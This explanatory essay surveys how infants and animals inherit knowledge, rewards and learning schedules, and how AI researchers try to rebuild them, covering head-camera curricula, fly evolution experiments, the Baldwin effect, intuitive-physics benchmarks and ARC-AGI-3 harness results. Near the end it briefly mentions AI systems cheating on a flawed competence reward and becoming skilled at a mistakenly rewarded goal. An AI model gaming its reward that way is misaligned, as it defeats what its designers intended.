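Vision gives better evidence of a natural curriculum than language does, because what babies see changes greatly as they learn to sit, reach and crawl. In 2016 Caitlin Fausey, Swapnaa Jayaraman and Linda Smith analysed 143 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of 34 children between one month and two years old. Faces were common in the youngest babies' views and became rarer with age, while hands became more common. Most of the hands were touching objects.

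*The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning*, a 2018 review by Smith and her colleagues, explains the change largely through the baby's body. A young baby can't go anywhere, so it sees whatever adults put in front of it, which is often their own faces at close range. An older baby sits up, handles toys and watches what other people do with them. The baby's growing abilities change its training material, so the genome doesn't need to contain a list of what to learn first.

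In *Curriculum Learning With Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Saber Sheybani and colleagues tested whether this order helps a generic learner. They grouped head-camera recordings by the babies' ages and trained networks on them without labels, in developmental, reversed or shuffled order. They then tested how useful the learned features were for other visual tasks. The networks that began with the youngest babies' videos did best. The reversed order used the same videos, so the benefit can't come only from their content.

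The researchers traced the benefit to the slowness and simplicity of the early videos. A baby lying in someone's arms sees a few large things that change gradually, which would suit a loss function that penalises abrupt changes. It may therefore matter less here that the baby sees faces than that the faces stay close and move slowly. The cameras recorded sharp pictures, however, so the experiment left out the blur that a newborn would see.

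Testing whether babies need this order is much harder. In 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds mittens that stuck to toys, so the babies could pick things up weeks before they normally could. After about two weeks of short play sessions, these babies explored objects more than other babies did. Later attempts to repeat the benefit have had mixed results. Nothing in the original finding suggests that handling objects early does harm, but a few minutes a day hardly changes a baby's overall experience.

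### When should order matter?

Luca Saglietti, Stefano Mannelli and Andrew Saxe (2022) studied a network simple enough to analyse mathematically, which had to find a few useful features among many irrelevant ones. It learned faster when the easy examples came first, if it saw each example only once. The advantage disappeared if it could store the examples and revisit them. Order mattered again when the researchers penalised later changes to the network's weights, to protect what it had learned in the easy phase. This penalty resembles the brake that Constantinescu and colleagues used to imitate a critical period.

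Children meet some of these conditions:

- Limited training: a child has to learn a language from far fewer words than most models receive, and can't wait years before recognising its parents.
- Noisy data: people interrupt one another, and a name often reaches a baby while it is looking at something else.
- No repetition: most scenes and sentences occur once. But the brain replays some experiences during sleep, which could weaken the effect of order.
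- Lasting early effects: critical periods protect early lessons in the visual cortex, but perhaps not in grammar.
- Limited capacity: the brain has far more connections than any of the networks in these experiments, so it is unlikely to run short in the way a small network does. Babies' attention is much more limited.

A curriculum is therefore more likely to help a baby than an ordinary language model that trains for a long time on shuffled text. The case is stronger for vision than for grammar, because in vision the baby's body changes the input and early experience has lasting effects. But most of the measured benefits are modest, and these experiments give no evidence that a better order would let language models learn from as few words as a child does.

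## When does selection favour inherited knowledge, and when inherited rewards?

Rewards, critical periods and a good order of lessons can help an animal learn. But learning takes time and involves mistakes, so it isn't obvious why evolution would leave an animal to learn anything that could have been innate.

### What has to stay the same

Evolutionary biologists usually say the answer depends on how often the world changes. Selection favours inheriting facts that hold in every generation, and learning those that change between generations but hold for most of an animal's life. Learning is wasted effort when a fact changes from day to day, because past experience doesn't help predict it.

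A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose a fly has to lay her eggs on one of two fruits, and only one is good for her young. Let p be the proportion of generations in which the usual fruit is the good one, and R the proportion of cases in which a fly's own experience points to the right fruit. A fly with an inborn preference for the usual fruit chooses correctly with probability p, and a fly that relies on experience does so with probability R. If learning has a cost c on the same scale, selection favours it when

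R − c > p

If the usual fruit is right in 90% of generations and experience is right in 80% of cases, the inborn preference wins even if learning doesn't reduce the payoff. If the two fruits are equally likely to be the good one, learning wins as long as it reduces the payoff by less than 0.3. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, point out that change can therefore select for or against learning. In this model, change between generations favours learning by lowering p, while change within a lifetime works against it by lowering R.

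An inherited reward also depends on some stability in the environment. A liking for sweetness is useful only while sweet things are nourishing, though where to find them can change every generation. So selection should favour an inborn response when both the goal and the best way to reach it are stable, and an inborn reward when only the goal is. Rigoli suggests that if the goals change, it may be better to learn them from other people.

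### Evolution in a fly cage

Fruit flies produce a new generation about every two weeks, so researchers can test these predictions directly. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) bred flies for 30 generations while varying how reliable their experience was and how often the same choice was best. Whether the flies evolved to learn depended on the combination of the two, as the theory predicts.

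In a second experiment, Dunlap and Stephens (2014, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*) tested what flies would evolve to learn about. In some populations only odour reliably signalled quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, and in others only colour did. After 40 generations, flies learned better about the type of cue that had been reliable for their ancestors than about the other type.

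These flies had inherited a bias that made some lessons easier to learn, not the knowledge that a particular smell is bad. The bias might lie in the learning rule, or the flies might have evolved to pay more attention to smells. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, in *Sinking In*, argue that attention explains why some fears are especially easy to learn. They also think that the other classic example, in which rats linked sickness with tastes more easily than with sights or sounds, hasn't held up. Researchers can't test whether the flies' bias lies in learning or attention, because the laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition*.

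The theory's other prediction, that learning shouldn't evolve when the best choice never changes, has done less well. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, offered flies a choice between orange and pineapple jelly for 47 generations. They bred some lines only from eggs laid on the pineapple and others only from eggs laid on the orange. In half the lines of each group, the flies could also learn which jelly to avoid, because the wrong one contained quinine for the first three hours. They then removed the quinine and bred from eggs laid three to six hours later.

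The lines that had the chance to learn became better at learning, even though the correct choice was the same in every generation. The formula above compares a fly that learns with one whose inborn preference is already perfect. Learning can also be an advantage while the preference is still weak, as Daniel Papaj had predicted in a 1994 model.

Learning also changed how fast the inborn preference evolved, but not in a consistent direction. Flies selected for pineapple evolved a stronger inborn preference if they could also learn, while flies selected for orange evolved a weaker one. Learning can slow evolution by letting flies with poor instincts choose correctly, which protects them from selection. It can speed evolution up if a partial instinct is useful only when learning completes it. The experiment doesn't show why learning sped up evolution for pineapple but slowed it for orange. An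 insecticide accident had also destroyed 14 of the 39 lines, leaving only four lines in each of three of the four selected groups.

### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

The Baldwin effect is the idea that learning can speed up the evolution of an instinct, even if parents don't pass on what they have learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated it with a deliberately extreme simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*.

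Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which is useless unless all 20 are right. One gene controls each connection. It can set the connection correctly (1), set it wrongly (0) or leave it to learning (?). The first generation has 1,000 organisms, and on average half of their genes are question marks, with the rest split equally between 1s and 0s. Each organism then makes up to 1,000 random guesses at the connections its genes have left open, and stops if it finds the right combination. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives its fitness, which determines its chance of becoming a parent, as

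fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

where i is the number of guesses it needed. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1.

Without learning, evolution has nothing to work with. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, and an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none. Learning turns this flat landscape into a slope. The formula gives these average fitnesses for an organism with no wrong genes:

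| Genes left to learning | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20 |

In the first generation, only about three organisms in 1,000 had no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). They left more offspring, and the wrong genes soon disappeared from the population. But after 50 generations, about 45% of the genes were still question marks. This is because going from ten question marks to five more than doubles an organism's fitness, but fixing the last five adds only 3% (see table), since an organism with five needs just 32 guesses on average. When Inman Harvey ran the simulation for 500 generations, the question marks became rarer but never vanished, because mutation kept producing new ones.

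Even in a perfectly stable world, selection may leave part of a skill to learning if animals learn that part quickly. If the same holds for infants, selection would do little to make innate what every baby learns within days. Selection for the last few genes needed to make a skill fully innate would be stronger if learning were slower or reduced fitness more.

Hinton and Nowlan exaggerated how badly evolution does without learning. They reported that evolution alone never solved their problem, and argued that mating would break up a correct set of genes faster than it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found a mistake in this argument. A correct organism has a fitness of 20, and about 1 in 19 of its offspring inherits the whole set, so it leaves an average of 20/19 correct offspring, which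 is slightly more than one and enough for the set to spread. In their simulations without learning, the correct set took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. Learning still makes success much faster and more reliable.

Hinton and Nowlan's most relevant point for the reward account, made in a footnote, is that an organism can only stop guessing at the right moment if it can recognise success. That ability therefore has to evolve before learning can guide anything. They suggest that some of today's instincts may have begun as goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn how to reach. If so, some innate knowledge evolved after the rewards that led animals to learn it.

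### Goals first, then instincts

David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulation in 1991 in which evolution could supply either kind of inheritance. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose the next move, and its inherited weights were only a starting point that learning could change. The evaluation network judged how good the current situation was, and stayed fixed for life. If e(t) is its judgement at time t, the reward for a move was

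reward = e(t + 1) − e(t)

so an agent learned to repeat whatever made its situation look better. Nothing guaranteed that the evaluation was sensible. An agent could inherit a liking for carnivores, and would then learn to approach them until one ate it.

Populations that could both evolve and learn survived longest. Those that could only learn did better than those that could only evolve. One reason is that a good evaluation is easier to find by mutation than a good set of actions. "Being near plants is good" is a single preference, but acting on it takes a different move for each direction a plant might be in.

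Ackley and Littman tracked which genes changed over the generations to find out what kept one long-lived population alive. Harmful mutations die out, so genes that matter for survival change less than others. Early on, the genes for evaluating plants were more stable than the genes for acting towards them, so survival depended on inherited goals and learning. Later, the action genes became more stable. Agents were now born approaching food and no longer had to learn to do so, which left the evaluation genes freer to drift.

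Good instincts can keep selection from removing faulty innate evaluations. An agent born with an instinct to flee carnivores rarely gets close enough to one for a faulty evaluation of it to do any harm. Ackley and Littman called this shielding. It implies that an animal's innate rewards will be least reliable in situations that its instincts normally prevent.

### Why the best reward isn't fitness

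Evolution "cares" only about reproduction, so it might seem that the ideal reward function would reward exactly that. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed in 2009 that this is usually wrong. They defined the optimal reward function as

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the complete life history of an agent that learns from the reward function r, and F(h) is the agent's lifetime fitness. E averages F(h) over the environments the agent might be born into and its luck in each, and argmax picks the r that makes this average largest. The agent only tries to get more r and never sees F.

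In one example from Singh and colleagues, an agent lives in a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness depends on how often it eats. The boxes are in different corners in different lives, so it can't inherit a route to them. In one version, the boxes contain no food for the first half of the agent's life, so an agent rewarded only for eating gets no reward for opening them during that time. Singh and colleagues searched through a large set of possible reward functions, and the best one also rewarded the agent for opening boxes. With this reward, the agent practised opening boxes before doing so was useful, and already knew how when the food appeared.

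A reward for opening boxes resembles curiosity or play, which also bring their benefits much later. The reward helps because the agent learns slowly and can't foresee that food will appear. An agent with unlimited foresight could do just as well with fitness as its reward. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses. If evolution gave an animal more knowledge, the rewards that suited it best would change, so it is difficult to work out inherited knowledge and inherited rewards separately.

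### Rewards that survive a change of body

In these experiments, the researchers searched for a good reward function by trying many. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) instead used gradient descent to train a network that produces rewards for agents playing video games. The rewards for most actions varied during a game, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions.

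In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zeyu Zheng and colleagues trained a reward function over whole lifetimes, each made up of many attempts at a task. In one task, the values of some objects changed between lifetimes, and the learned reward encouraged each new agent to learn the objects' values and then collect the best ones. When the researchers changed the controls, for example so that "left" moved the agent right, new agents still learned well from the old reward function, but agents that had inherited a learned policy, or way of acting, did badly. The reward function also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm.

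This is an advantage of inherited rewards, since bodies also change in evolution. A mutation that lengthens an animal's legs could disrupt an inborn way of walking, but the animal would still learn to walk if it were rewarded for reaching its mother. However, the test changed only how the agents could act, not what was good for them. If the most valuable object had become poisonous in every lifetime, an inherited liking for it would have harmed them.

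### What can simulations like these show?

Each of these simulations shows that a process can work, but not that it shaped any real brain. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), for instance, describes a model much like Hinton and Nowlan's but without learning. Organisms work in groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has the correct version. The average number of correct genes still rises quickly from 6 to 16, so cooperation can help evolution reach the correct genes in the same way as learning. Houghton calls his simulation "a demonstration rather than any sort of proof", and neither it nor Hinton and Nowlan's can establish whether cooperation or learning mattered more in human ancestors.

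The results also depend on modelling choices that are not based on biological measurements. Hinton and Nowlan gave partial solutions no value, which made learning look as useful as possible. Singh and colleagues decided when the food would appear. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, add that environmental "change" is defined differently across models, and that the models often apply poorly to natural systems. The fly experiments are better evidence because they used real animals, but they concern simple choices about food and egg-laying. No experiment has bred animals to test whether selection produces a new reward or new knowledge about the world. Heyes and colleagues report little direct evidence that the Baldwin effect has happened in nature.

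### Do bigger brains need to inherit less?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI, has argued that inherited knowledge becomes less valuable as an animal learns more in its lifetime. He measures lifetime learning by multiplying the brain's size by its training time, and estimates about 10²⁵ operations for a human and 10²¹ for a cat. With 10,000 times as much computation for learning, a human would soon learn to act better than its genes could have specified. He thinks inherited rewards still matter because even a powerful learner needs something to aim for, though much of that could be a general drive to gain information and keep options open.

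Byrnes agrees that humans learn a great deal but thinks evolution would also have added specific rewards, such as one for standing up. If two learners had the same body and general drive, but only one also got a reward for standing, that one would learn faster. A specific inherited reward might therefore benefit even a learner that could eventually manage without it.

Animals that walk soon after birth are a problem for the simplest version of Cannell's argument. Horses have much larger brains than cats and live longer, so by his measure they should inherit less. But a foal can walk within hours, while a kitten takes about three weeks. An elephant calf also walks within hours, although an adult elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's. Such animals also have some knowledge of their surroundings soon after birth. Gibson and Walk found that day-old goats avoided the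 deep side of a visual cliff.

Comparing species by age since birth is misleading, however, because some are born at a much later stage of development. In 2009 Martin Garwicz, Maria Christensson and Elia Psouni compared the time from conception to walking in 24 mammal species. Adult brain size predicted most of the variation, and humans fitted the pattern. Foals are therefore less exceptional than they look, but they still take their first steps without having practised on solid ground.

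Cannell's argument could still be right about abilities that an animal has years to use and improve. But for an ability it needs on its first day, how much it could learn over a lifetime is irrelevant, because an animal that can't keep up with the herd may not live long enough to learn. An elephant calf, for example, walks almost immediately but takes months to gain control of its trunk. It can survive this delay because it drinks with its mouth until then.

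## How hard is innate knowledge to rebuild?

Engineers can't repeat the millions of years of selection behind a foal's first steps, but they can program a piece of core knowledge into a machine, or give the machine a general learning rule and see whether the same knowledge appears. They can also record all of the machine's input. They can then test whether a machine can learn what an infant knows about objects, and whether it can do so with no more experience than an infant has.

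### The case for building it in

In 2017 Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that machines need "start-up software" for understanding objects and people. In one of their examples, the video game Frostbite, a network with about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as well as a person with two hours of practice. The person could see at once that the screen showed objects and a character who could jump between them. Lake and his colleagues didn't insist that this software was innate, since a machine would need it early even if babies learned it in their first months.

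The psychologist Gary Marcus went further in 2018, listing ten things that engineers should consider building in, including representations of objects, paths, causes and enduring individuals. A few months earlier he had debated Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who wanted to build in as little as possible.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Machine Common Sense programme in the same year. In one part, DARPA asked teams to build systems that learn as infants do about objects, agents and places, three of Spelke's core domains, and to test them against what babies can do by 18 months. Another part was meant to produce systems that learn common sense by reading the web.

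The programme produced useful tests of infant-like knowledge. In one, reported in 2023, Gala Stojnić, Moira Dillon and their colleagues found that 11-month-olds expected a moving shape to go to the same object even after that object had changed places. The neural networks they tested did not capture this expectation. The programme also funded robots that adapt to rough ground, which is impressive but has little to do with core knowledge.

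Programming the physics is fairly easy, since video game developers do it all the time. In 2019 Kevin Smith and colleagues, including Spelke, built a system called ADEPT that used a hand-written physics engine to predict where objects should go. But a physics engine needs a list of objects, and a camera supplies only pixels.

### A network that starts with objects

Researchers at DeepMind tried a compromise. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, built a network called PLATO that starts with objects as its units but has to learn how they behave. It works in four steps:

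1. The simulator that makes the training videos also supplies a mask for each object, which marks the pixels that belong to it.
2. A perception module, trained beforehand to reconstruct objects, compresses each one into 16 numbers.
3. A memory keeps a separate history for each object. The masks show which object is which from one frame to the next.
4. A prediction module uses these histories, and the ways objects affect one another, to predict every object's numbers in the next frame.

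Piloto and colleagues then borrowed the violation-of-expectation method. They measured "surprise" as the network's total prediction error over a video, and counted the network as correct if the error was higher for impossible videos than for matched possible ones. Guessing would score 50%. They made the impossible videos by rejoining pieces of the possible ones, so both kinds contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A network therefore couldn't succeed just by noticing an odd frame or a sudden jump.

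For comparison, they built a network that compressed the whole scene into a single list of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO uses for eight objects:

| What the videos tested | PLATO | Network without separate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects follow connected paths | 89% | 71% |
| Inertia: objects don't change direction without a cause | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
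| Persistence: objects don't vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep their shape and other properties | 66% | 49% |

The network without objects varied a lot between training runs, so the small gap for inertia means little. But it was at chance on three of the five concepts, even though its prediction module had about four million more parameters than PLATO's. PLATO also did well on videos from ADEPT's test set without further training, scoring 97% on one version of the rotating screen from Baillargeon's experiments and 79% on another.

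Piloto and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how much data PLATO needed. They say that the full set of 300,000 videos equals about 52 days of visual experience, and that 50,000 videos, or 28 hours, were enough for an average score of 75%. But six times 28 hours is only seven days. If the 52-day figure is right, the smaller set comes to almost nine days. The smaller set also covers only the training of the prediction module.

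PLATO's main advantage over a baby, however, is the masks. They divide a scene into objects and keep track of each one, which is a large part of what Spelke's object system does. PLATO shows that a learner can acquire continuity and solidity from experience if the scene is already divided into objects for it. The masks alone weren't enough, since an untrained version failed. Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far but has limits.

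Engineers no longer have to get masks from a simulator, because models such as Meta's Segment Anything (2023) can outline objects in ordinary photographs. But Segment Anything learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images, so its success doesn't explain how a baby finds objects.

### A network that has to find them

LeCun prefers to let a network learn its own description of the world. He and his colleagues tested this approach in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas et al., 2025), using V-JEPA, a network that Meta had developed to recognise actions.

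V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with large blocks hidden. An encoder f turns the visible part, x, into a list of numbers, and a predictor p uses these to guess the numbers that would describe the hidden part, y. Training reduces the error

‖p(f(x)) − f̄(y)‖₁

where the bars and the small 1 mean adding up the absolute differences. f̄ is a second encoder whose weights are a running average of f's. This helps to stop the encoder from giving every video the same description.

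Predicting a description instead of pixels lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of moving leaves. Nothing in the design represents objects. After training, the researchers gave V-JEPA the first frames of a test video, had it predict the rest, and again used the prediction error as a measure of surprise.

V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer animations about whether objects persist, move continuously and keep their shape. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more kinds of event, and 62% on InfLevel, a set of filmed scenes that Baillargeon and Marcus helped to design. Untrained networks, a network that learned to fill in missing pixels, and two large models trained mainly on text all scored close to chance on IntPhys.

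Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. The evidence supports this well for some principles in simple scenes. But V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions in GRASP. It also failed on solidity in InfLevel, although that test requires remembering an earlier scene, which V-JEPA can't do. Solidity is one of the principles with the strongest evidence from infants, and PLATO learned it when it represented scenes as separate objects.

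### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test because V-JEPA had scored almost perfectly on the old one. The new test's 1,416 videos have realistic lighting and cluttered backgrounds, and in many of them the camera turns away from an object and back. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that has a brick in the way in only some of the videos, so the same movement is possible in one video and impossible in another.

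| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did at least as well as people on the private test videos of the original IntPhys. The models' main-set scores on IntPhys 2 are the best from several settings, so if anything they are too high. According to Meta, V-JEPA 2 had trained on more than a million hours of video, which is over a century of continuous watching. This raised the score by less than four points.

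Part of the problem is probably memory. V-JEPA processes clips of three or four seconds, while IntPhys 2 often hides objects for longer than earlier tests did. If the network no longer holds any information about a hidden ball, it can't predict that the ball will return, so the ball's absence won't register as an error. If so, the network lacks a general piece of architecture, and adding knowledge about objects wouldn't help by itself.

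Another possibility is that the networks contain more information about physics than their prediction errors show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested this by training small classifiers to identify impossible videos using the networks' internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from roughly 55% to 68%, including for networks that generate video. So the information seems to be weak or hard to extract, as well as poorly used.

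The human scores come from adults, and nobody knows how a five-month-old would do on IntPhys 2. Baillargeon's babies watched one screen and one box on a bare stage. The networks' failures show that they lack an adult's robust understanding, but they don't show that the networks know less than a baby. The only commercial model in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from 2025, and newer models may do better.

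### Surprised by what?

V-JEPA could also succeed on simple scenes by detecting unusual patterns of motion on the screen rather than violations of physics, since an object that teleports produces both. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) separated the two by transforming the test videos. Mirroring a video, turning it upside down and running it backwards all preserve the statistics of motion. Mirroring leaves the events as physically possible as they were, but the other two transformations make events involving gravity or momentum impossible.

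On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for the upside-down and backwards videos but not for the mirrored ones, as it should. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had its best score, the pattern was reversed. These results come from a conference abstract covering two sets of videos, but they make the 98% score harder to interpret.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used an even simpler scene, in which a ball falls towards either a platform or a gap. The ball should stop at the platform and fall through the gap. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it, so in this scene the error followed the motion and not the physics. The result comes from a preprint and needs independent confirmation.

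Scores also depend on where in the video the error is measured. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked the part of each video that showed the violation and measured the error only there. On PLATO's continuity videos, one V-JEPA network scored about 80% by the usual method but 54% by this one. Much of its apparent success had come from irrelevant parts of the picture. A larger V-JEPA network's score rose from about 68% to 73%, so the usual method can also hide a correct response.

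Critics of the infant experiments raised a similar objection, suggesting that babies simply liked watching the screen move. Psychologists responded with control conditions and other measures, and tests of video models need these too.

### Learning from a baby's camera

Babies as young as two and a half months look longer at an object that seems to teleport between two screens. By then they have had about 600 waking hours to learn about objects. V-JEPA's largest single source of training video, a collection of online tutorials, lasts about 130,000 hours, or 15 years.

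Garrido and colleagues found that a network trained on only 128 hours of the tutorials still scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys. However, they kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. A baby may replay some of its day during sleep, but hardly on that scale. Tutorials are also filmed so that viewers can see what is happening, while a baby's view can be blocked.

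For a more realistic test, researchers train models on video from cameras worn on children's heads. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance. But V-JEPA 2, trained on internet video, scored only 52%, so the test was too hard to show whether a child's view is better or worse training data.

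Xu and Cai used easier tests and a larger collection, BabyView, with about 868 hours of video from children aged 6 to 36 months. Their network scored near 50% on PLATO's videos and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

These networks may have had too little training. By Xu and Cai's count, the BabyView network processed about 1,500 hours of video, less than two passes through its videos, and the SAYCam network processed about 260 hours, less than one pass. So neither experiment shows that 868 hours of a baby's view contain too little information. Training the BabyView network for the equivalent of 30 years, as Garrido and colleagues did with the tutorials, would be a much fairer comparison.

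Su and colleagues suggest that networks also need information about how the child is moving. When a baby turns its head and a toy disappears from view, the baby knows that it caused the change. A network's input shows only the toy disappearing. The suggestion is plausible, and researchers could test it because BabyView's cameras recorded their own movement. However, babies don't need to reach for objects to learn about them, since they pass some tests before they can reach well.

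Networks trained on children's recordings have learned more about objects and words than about physics. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and their colleagues trained one on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a single SAYCam child, around 1% of the child's waking life between 6 and 25 months. The network learned to form similar representations of a scene and the words spoken during it. It matched a word such as "ball" to the correct one of four pictures from the child's recordings about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 35% when the pictures showed unfamiliar examples on plain backgrounds.

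That is good evidence that a generic learner can link some nouns to things from part of one child's experience. But the network received the speech already divided into words, and the test covered only names for visible things. Emin Orhan and Lake also found that networks with no built-in concept of an object, trained only on children's head-camera videos, reached about 70% of the performance of a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs.

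### The same upbringing for a chick and a network

Comparisons with children can't control for what the child has seen outside the recordings. Justin Wood's experiments with chicks avoid this problem, because every object the bird sees appears on the screens in its chamber. In 2013 Wood reported that chicks raised with a single virtual object, shown from a narrow range of angles, could recognise it from new angles.

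Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2023) then built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They trained networks on these images using the simple rule that views close together in time should have similar descriptions. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. Unlike the chicks, the networks needed an extra classifier trained on labelled images to give their answers. Even so, the result seriously challenges the common claim that networks always need more data than animals, at least for recognising objects.

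Object persistence may be different. In a 2024 preprint, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and their colleagues raised chicks in a world where objects teleported whenever they were out of sight. The chicks saw thousands of these events and not one normal disappearance, yet they later searched for a hidden object where it would be if objects didn't teleport. A network that learns only by predicting what comes next ought to learn that hidden objects teleport, since in that world they always do.

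This is some of the best evidence for an expectation that an animal doesn't learn from what it sees. It also shows why a model can match an animal's score without rebuilding what the animal inherited. V-JEPA and a chick might both expect objects to persist after seeing a normal world, and we could only tell where the expectation came from by showing them an abnormal one. Training V-JEPA on the chicks' videos would be a cheap and informative experiment.

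### Puzzles that assume core knowledge

In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test around Spelke's theory. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on core knowledge, so knowing English or history shouldn't help. Core knowledge includes the ideas that objects hold together, persist and affect one another by contact, along with goals, counting and simple geometry.

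Two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each puzzle in the harder second version was solved by at least two members of the public without training. Machines did very badly for years, which seemed to support Marcus.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9% at a lower cost.

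The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only notes that the model chooses to keep, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its extra reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

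Much of what looked like missing knowledge was therefore missing memory. Astra's scores make it hard to argue that people must build core knowledge into machines by hand before the machines can solve problems that depend on it. But the games don't directly test what babies know, because they also require planning that no infant could manage.

They also don't show how little experience is enough. Large language models train on huge amounts of text, including many descriptions of things that fall, roll and block one another. Machines can largely match the ability on puzzles and simple animations, but the models tested so far can't on realistic video. None has shown a young infant's full range of object knowledge after only an infant's experience. To show that, a network would have to learn from a few hundred hours of what a baby sees, without repeating them thousands of times, and then pass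 the original infant tests, including those for solidity.

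## How hard would innate rewards and schedules be to rebuild, and are they harder than knowledge?

Networks can learn a good deal of what infants know about objects from recordings, without anyone writing the knowledge down. Rewards and schedules may be easier or harder to rebuild than that, depending on what "harder" means. Four measures seem useful:

- Amount to specify: how much designers have to write themselves instead of leaving it to learning.
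- Presence in data: whether a learner could pick it up from ordinary recordings and text.
- Ease of checking: whether a cheap test can show that the machine has it.
- Cost of an error: what happens if the designers get it slightly wrong.

The comparison should treat two kinds of innate reward separately. Some, such as curiosity, mainly help an animal become good at things, while others make it care how someone else is doing.

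| | Knowledge of objects and places | Rewards for competence | Rewards for concern for others | Schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to specify | Little, if a network can learn it | Perhaps a few drives | Disputed: a few circuits or hundreds | Mostly times and rates |
| Presence in data | High | Many tasks come with their own score | Text describes concern, but describing it may not instil it | Partial: scientists can measure how children mature |
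| Ease of checking | Good, though tests can mislead | Good where a task has a clear result | Poor | Good, if the finished network has a clear score |
| Cost of an error | Usually low, because more data can correct it | Wasted training, or cheating | Potentially very high | Usually a wasted training run |

These ratings are rough judgements. They suggest that rewards for competence are no harder to rebuild than knowledge, but that rewards for concern are harder on at least three of the four measures.

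### Why data correct beliefs but not rewards

If a network wrongly expects balls to fall through shelves, a video of a ball landing on a shelf produces a prediction error, which training reduces. Training doesn't correct a mistaken reward this way. If engineers accidentally reward a robot for breaking shelves, training makes it better at breaking them.

Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If a programmer swapped the two numbers, the program would become an expert at losing. The change to the code is tiny, but more practice would not correct the mistake.

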